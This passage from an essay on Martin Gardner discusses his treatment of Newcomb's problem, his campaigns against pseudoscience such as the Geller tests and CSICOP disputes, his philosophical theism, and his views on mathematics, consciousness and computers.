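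A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not have the gene for it. If the man is S's son, he will die of it too. The same gene produces a tendency toward scholarship. The man has to choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers to be an academic. But he reasons that choosing graduate school would make it likely that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball to avoid an early death.

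Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's career is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. In Nozick's view, statistical dependence is therefore not enough to defeat the dominance argument. The choice has to influence the state of the world, and it does not influence what is already in box 2.

He then warned readers not to rely too heavily on the example, because whatever makes one case clear and another difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who argues from a parallel case must explain why the difficult case is less clear, without giving a reason that would justify a different decision. Nozick held one-boxers to the same standard, including a reader who had called the problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly.

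Nozick's two cases differ in at least one way that might matter. Everyone understands how the gene works, but no one has explained how the predictor works. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright say they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents. If they couldn't rule out some influence, they think they would have reason to take only one.

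Nozick leaned toward two-boxing without much enthusiasm, and ended his column by complaining that the letters had started him thinking about the problem again. By the 1990s, Slate reports, he thought people should give both arguments some weight. His evidence was that committed two-boxers switch if box 1 contains only $1, and most one-boxers switch if it contains $900,000. The one-boxers' switch is weaker evidence than it looks. With $900,000 in box 1, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is more than 95 percent accurate, so someone who doubts that it is can switch and still accept the expected-utility argument. But a two-boxer who fully trusts the dominance argument should still take both boxes for the extra dollar.

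### Gardner's own answer

Gardner ended the July column by asking whether the paradox might show that such a predictor is impossible. He gave his own answer in an addendum to the columns in his 1986 collection, *Knotted Doughnuts*. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a 2026 chapter in French, recounts that Gardner compared the predictor to a barber who shaves all and only the men in a village who do not shave themselves. No such barber can exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he did not.

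Gardner believed that contradictions of this kind can arise whenever a prediction interacts with the event it predicts. In one of his examples, a computer has to predict whether something will happen in the next three minutes by turning on a green light for "no" or a red light for "yes". If someone asks it whether the green light will go on, either answer is wrong.

Gardner thought Newcomb's problem contains one flawless argument that taking one box maximizes the reward and another that taking both does. Both conclusions can't be true, so he concluded that the predictor can't exist, even if it is right only 51 percent of the time. If he were offered the boxes, he would suspect a hoax or a badly controlled experiment and take both. He might take just one if he could persuade himself that the predictor was real, but he compared believing that to believing that 91 is a prime number while putting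 91 eggs into 13 boxes of seven.

A predictor can easily beat 51 percent, however. Slate points out that always predicting one-boxing would have been right for more than 70 percent of the letter writers who chose a side. Gardner could have answered that this predictor creates no paradox, because it would always fill box 2 and everyone should therefore take both boxes. The calculation that gives 0.5005 would not apply, since it assumes the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

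But a psychologist who interviewed people beforehand might well predict the choices of 60 percent of each group correctly. The expected-utility argument would then favor one-boxing, by $600,000 to $401,000, and the dominance argument would still favor two-boxing. Such a psychologist could exist, whereas Gardner's computer fails because the light that announces its prediction is also the thing it is predicting. The contents of box 2 stay hidden until the person has chosen, so nobody can look at the prediction and do the opposite. If the situation can occur and the two arguments still conflict, at least one of them is flawed. Nozick held this position from the start, and it is more convincing than Gardner's.

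The philosophers Maitzen and Wilson reject the problem on other grounds. They argue that it contains a hidden regress that makes it impossible to understand, and therefore impossible to solve.

### After the column

Professional philosophers, unlike Gardner's correspondents, lean toward taking both boxes. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 292 chose two boxes and 198 chose one, according to the online essay *Newcomb's Problem*. Theists were slightly more likely to take one box, though Gardner, a theist, would have taken both. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, the gap was narrower, with about 39 percent choosing two boxes and 31 percent choosing one.

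*Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* reports that many people now consider the paradox solved, thanks to a 2013 paper by Benford and the mathematician David Wolpert. They argue that the story is vague enough to describe two games with different probabilities, and that each game has one correct answer. If so, Newcomb's problem has the same defect as Gardner's puzzle about Mr. Smith. But the philosophers were still divided in 2020, and people who accept the analysis can still disagree about which game the story describes.

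Gardner was still following the debate in 1990. When the editor of a newsletter for a high-IQ society sent him a paper on the problem, he replied with his latest remarks and a bibliography of 27 works published between 1969 and 1985, as Langan (1990) describes.

It is much less clear how many people learned of the problem from Gardner. Slate and MathWorld cite his column, but their writers may have learned of the problem elsewhere, and Benford had heard about it from Newcomb himself. Philosophers could also read Nozick's essay. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit published their defense of one-boxing in 1972, a year before Gardner wrote about the problem. In the 27 comments under *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, readers argue at length about the predictor without mentioning Gardner.

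## What did Gardner reject as pseudoscience, and what did he believe?

In high school, Gardner read George McCready Price, a Seventh-day Adventist who wrote on geology, and decided that evolution was false. He lost his fundamentalist beliefs at the University of Chicago. In December 1950 he published "The Hermit Scientist", his first article against pseudoscience. In it he attacked Price's geology, flying saucers, Wilhelm Reich's "orgone" therapy and L. Ron Hubbard's dianetics, a new system of mental healing.

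A school friend who had become a literary agent suggested that Gardner expand the article into a book. Putnam published *In the Name of Science* in 1952, but it sold so badly that the firm soon got rid of its stock cheaply. Dover reissued it in 1957 as *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, and it became one of Dover's best sellers.

### How to recognize a crank

Gardner thought there was no sharp line between science and pseudoscience. At one extreme he put ideas that are almost certainly false, such as the dianetic claim that a day-old embryo can record its mother's conversations. At the other he put those that are almost certainly true, such as that the Earth is round. Between them were theories that lacked enough data, and his example was the expanding universe. The skeptic Michael Shermer points out in Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) that this theory has since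 moved to the "true" end.

Gardner also described the people who hold false theories. The most important trait of a crank, he thought, is working in almost total isolation from colleagues. The next is a tendency toward paranoia, which takes five forms:

- Cranks consider themselves geniuses.
- They think their colleagues are all ignorant.
- They believe that journals and learned societies persecute them, and never suspect that they have made a mistake.
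- They attack the greatest scientists and the best-established theories.
- They often write in jargon, some of which they have invented.

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychoanalyst, fits part of this description, though invented jargon is more typical of Hubbard. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950) he argued from ancient myths and scriptures that Venus had once been a comet and had passed close to the Earth in historical times. He worked outside astronomy, took his theory directly to the public and contradicted the accepted account of how planets move. He also complained of persecution, with some justification, because some astronomers had pressed his publisher to drop the book.

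None of these traits shows whether Venus was ever a comet. They may help a busy scientist decide which manuscripts to read, but somebody still has to check the evidence. In a later letter, which Mörck (2018) quotes in a review of *Dear Martin / Dear Marcello*, Gardner gave a better definition of a crank as someone who "passionately believes in his system" but is for some reason blind to the evidence against it.

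In 1950 Gardner predicted that people would soon lose interest in Velikovsky and Hubbard. Velikovsky has few followers left, but Hubbard's followers built the Church of Scientology.

### What a magician sees

In 1972 and 1973 the physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, of the Stanford Research Institute, tested Uri Geller, a performer famous for bending spoons, which he said he did with psychic powers. In one test an experimenter shook a die in a closed steel box, and Geller wrote down which face was up. He passed on two of the ten trials and was right on the other eight. The chance of guessing a die correctly eight times in a row is about 1 in 1.7 million. Puthoff and Targ published the result in *Nature* in 1974.

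Gardner investigated the test in *How Not to Test a Psychic* (1983). The *Nature* article did not mention who had shaken the box, how long Geller took or whether he could touch it. Targ later told a journalist that Geller had been free to put his hands on it. In 1981 Puthoff told Gardner that they had filmed only one trial, on which Geller declined to guess. Puthoff also wrote that the trials had taken "two or three" days, although he had told the magician James Randi that they took a week. When Gardner asked whether anyone had kept records, Puthoff said he had now checked them and the trials had taken three days. Gardner offered to pay for photocopies of the records and got no reply.

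Gardner believed that Geller had peeked into the box by a method similar to one Randi had suggested, but he had no direct evidence. In a 2010 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Geller denied its reviewer's allegations about him. But Gardner's main objection holds whether or not Geller peeked. The figure of 1 in 1.7 million is the probability of eight lucky guesses and has no bearing on the probability that Geller could see the die. Anyone using it as evidence of clairvoyance must first rule out cheating, which Gardner thought required either a knowledgeable magician in the room or an unbroken recording of all ten trials.

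Magicians can help investigate claims of psychic powers because they know where to look for tricks. In *The New York Review of Books* in 1980, Gardner explained how the French performer Jean-Pierre Girard had seemed to bend an aluminum bar on television. By Gardner's account, the bar was already bent, and Girard first held it at an angle that hid the bend. He then stroked the air above the bar with one hand while slowly turning it with the other to reveal the bend. Gardner was replying to Charles Crussard, a metallurgist who believed in Girard's powers and said that seven magicians had found no sign of faking. Gardner asked who they were and whether they had been present. He joked that scientists like Crussard will admit they can't explain how a conjuror makes an elephant vanish, then declare the next day that no conjuring could have moved a pill bottle three inches.

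The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, reviewing Gardner's *Science: Good, Bad and Bogus* in 1982, agreed that anyone testing psychics should bring in a magician. Gould studied snails, which don't try to deceive researchers, and he knew this work had prepared him poorly for people who might. He also complained that Gardner too often called a trick simple without explaining it and wrote about Geller too many times.

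### The committee and its critics

According to *Skeptical Inquirer* (2015), by January 1974 Gardner was angry enough about the popularity of the occult to withdraw his books from one of his publishers, Crowell, over nonsense it had just published. In 1976 he joined the philosopher Paul Kurtz, Randi, the psychologist Ray Hyman and the sociologist Marcello Truzzi in founding the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal, or CSICOP. Gardner wrote a regular column for its magazine, *Skeptical Inquirer*, from 1983 to 2002, first called "Notes of a Psi-Watcher" and later "Notes of a Fringe-Watcher". He still contributed occasionally in 2010, the year he died.

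The founders disagreed about what the magazine was for. Truzzi wanted a scholarly journal that would give unorthodox claims a fair hearing, while Gardner wanted a "bad-tempered magazine" that would be "perpetually skirting libel laws". Truzzi resigned in 1977 and started his own journal. According to Skeptical Inquirer's *The Martin Gardner Correspondence with Marcello Truzzi* (2017), Truzzi thought CSICOP was breaking its promise not to dismiss claims without examining them, and Gardner thought Truzzi was making nonsense respectable.

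Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic powers, made similar complaints. Wehrstein's *Martin Gardner*, an article in the Psi Encyclopedia, collects many of them. J. L. Randall objected to Gardner's insults and wanted him to submit his criticisms to scientific journals. George Hansen pointed out that Gardner concentrated on people who claimed special gifts, although most experiments used ordinary volunteers. Milan Ryzl, who had tested the Czech psychic Pavel Stepanek, revealed that Gardner had written to Stepanek suggesting that he publish an account of how he cheated, and had offered to help with publicity. Gardner seems to have decided that Stepanek was cheating before he had a confession or any other proof.

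Gardner replied that different claims deserve different treatment. He did not consider J. B. Rhine, who ran the best-known experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP), a crank. He repeatedly said that psychic powers were possible, but he thought the evidence was much too weak for such extraordinary claims. He told Truzzi that some other claims were so extreme that they called for horselaughs instead of arguments.

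Gardner could argue in detail when he chose to. In 1966, Rhine's colleague J. G. Pratt protested at the "scorn and ridicule" in one of Gardner's reviews. Pratt had tested Hubert Pearce, a divinity student who guessed at cards that were in another room, and a critic had suggested that Pearce could have spied on the cards from an office across the corridor. Pratt said a true floor plan would show this was impossible. In his published reply, Gardner asked why Pratt had never printed the plan, and pointed out that Pearce could have stood on a chair in the corridor and looked through the window above Pratt's door. Gardner also corrected two factual errors of his own.

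His treatment of Michel Gauquelin is harder to defend. Gauquelin, a French psychologist, had reported that champion athletes were unusually likely to be born when Mars was in certain parts of the sky. Anyone with enough birth records can check this claim, and it involves no performer who might cheat. Gardner called the idea that planets influence people "too outrageous to justify trying to test it". Other members of CSICOP tested it anyway, which led to accusations of a cover-up, several resignations and a policy of doing no more research. Gardner had good reason to think Gauquelin was wrong, and so to demand very strong evidence. But Truzzi was right about this case, because a horselaugh gives a reader who has seen Gauquelin's figures no reason to doubt them.

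Gardner did not think skeptics were winning against pseudoscience. In 1997 he told Shermer, in an interview reprinted as *Martin Gardner 1914–2010*, that he didn't know how much good the skeptical movement was doing. Astrology columns, he said, had been rare in newspapers a century earlier and were now in almost every paper. Around 2005 he told Albers that *Skeptical Inquirer* might be reaching a few journalists, but that it was "a losing battle" and the magazine "preaches to the choir". He worried most about people who relied on alternative medicine instead of seeing a doctor. When his local paper advertised dangerous diet drugs, he wrote to object. The paper always printed his letters but kept running the advertisements.

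### The case for believing anyway

Gardner called *The Whys of a Philosophical Scrivener* (1983) his favorite of his books because it set out everything he believed. He believed in a personal God, an afterlife and prayer, but in no established religion. He called this position philosophical theism and placed himself in the tradition of Kant, William James and the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno. Many readers who knew him as a skeptic had assumed he was an atheist.

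His argument, which he took mainly from James's essay "The Will to Believe", has four steps:

1. No argument or evidence proves that God exists.
2. No argument or evidence strongly contradicts God's existence either.
3. The question is overwhelmingly important to some people, and they cannot be content to leave it open.
4. Such people have a right to believe for emotional reasons, if believing satisfies them.

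Gardner devoted a chapter to the first premise, rejecting the traditional proofs of God's existence. The third premise described Gardner himself. He had no objection to agnostics, but he was one of those people who "cannot not make the leap". He also believed in an afterlife because he thought a just God would not let everything end at death, when an earthquake can kill a thousand people regardless of what they deserve.

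The second premise is the hardest to defend, because Gardner admitted that atheists have the better arguments. The strongest is the argument from evil, that an all-powerful and good God would not allow so much senseless suffering. Gardner knew of no good answer to it, and told Shermer that his belief was "really against the evidence and against the odds". That is hard to reconcile with James's condition. Gardner could say that the argument is powerful but not conclusive, since God may have reasons that people can't understand, but he would not have accepted that defense from someone who believed in Geller.

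Shermer asked whether New Age believers could use the same four steps. Gardner replied that they couldn't, because evidence can count against beliefs like reincarnation and ESP. But he conceived of God as so far beyond nature that no observation bears on whether God exists. He called himself a "theological positivist" because he accepted Carnap's test and agreed that claims about God's nature fail it.

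Prayer is the hardest part of his belief to protect in this way. In *The Whys* he held that asking God for something can make a difference, which sounds like a claim about what happens in the world. He imagined several ways this might work, without claiming that any was true, only to show that the idea isn't self-contradictory. He told Scientific American in 1995 that God does not interrupt natural laws, and told Shermer that he wouldn't pray for better weather. Expecting prayer to change less left less for anyone to test. Truzzi remarked that Gardner had to reject the usual definition of "paranormal" to avoid being a paranormalist himself.

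Gardner made the charge of special treatment against himself in *The New York Review of Books* in December 1983, when he reviewed his own book under the pseudonym George Groth. Groth ridicules Gardner's taste in poetry, his politics and his "simpleminded" faith. His most serious complaint is that Gardner made his faith impossible to refute by granting everything that atheists say about evil and believing anyway. He then quotes Bertrand Russell, one of Gardner's heroes, who asked why people despise the refusal to face unpleasant facts in ordinary life but admire it in religion. The review's last sentence reveals that Groth is Gardner. A friend had suggested the joke, and Gardner heard that some people took Groth's advice and didn't buy the book.

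Gardner clearly understood the objection, but he didn't answer it in the review. His best defense is that he treated ethics much the same way. He thought people could judge a society by how well it meets human needs, but only after assuming, for example, that it is better to be alive than dead, which he said neither logic nor evidence can establish. But almost everyone needs some assumption like that in order to act, whereas many people live without believing in God. Gardner did apply a gentler standard to his own faith, though he was open about it and never asked anyone to accept his belief as knowledge.

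### Numbers, minds and computers

In the first chapter of *The Whys*, Gardner attacks solipsism, the view that only oneself exists. He believed in a world with a mathematical structure that does not depend on human minds. Carnap had defended talk of an external world only on the grounds that it was the more efficient language, but Gardner sided with Russell, who thought the world really existed.

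He held a similar view of mathematics. He told Albers that a prime number with a trillion digits is prime even if nobody knows it, just as Andromeda was a spiral before anyone saw it. He thought numbers are independent of people and cultures, though they do not exist the way stones do. He also said that a proof is certain only within a formal system, so Pythagoras's theorem holds in Euclid's geometry but fails in others. These two views are compatible if the fact that is independent of people is that the theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, which would be true even if nobody had proved it.

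Gardner was a mysterian about consciousness. He thought that nobody had any idea how the brain makes itself aware and that human beings might never find out, because the answer could be as far beyond them as calculus is beyond a chimpanzee. He thought creatures with bigger brains might solve it in a million years. He took the same view of free will. He argued that if earlier events determine every choice, the result is fatalism, and if they don't, a choice is like the spin of a roulette wheel in the brain, which isn't freedom either. Carnap thought that predictable choices could still be free, but Gardner didn't think this solved the problem and considered free will a mystery.

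Around 2005 he told Albers that free will and self-awareness are "two names for the same thing". He argued that nobody can imagine having free will without being self-aware, because a person without self-awareness would be like an automaton. This shows at most that free will requires self-awareness. To show that they are the same, Gardner would also have to rule out a being that is aware of itself but has no control over what it does, which is not hard to imagine.

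In the same interview he was incredulous about the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that computers would be self-aware and have free will within about 40 years. Gardner had written the foreword to Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in 1997 he agreed with Penrose that replicating a human being would take a kind of computer that nobody yet knew how to build. He accepted that year that the best chess player now seemed to be a computer, but said that chess computers no more "know" they are playing chess than a lawn mower "knows" it is mowing. That was a point about consciousness, whereas his prediction that computers would not match Einstein's creativity for "a long, long time" was about their abilities.
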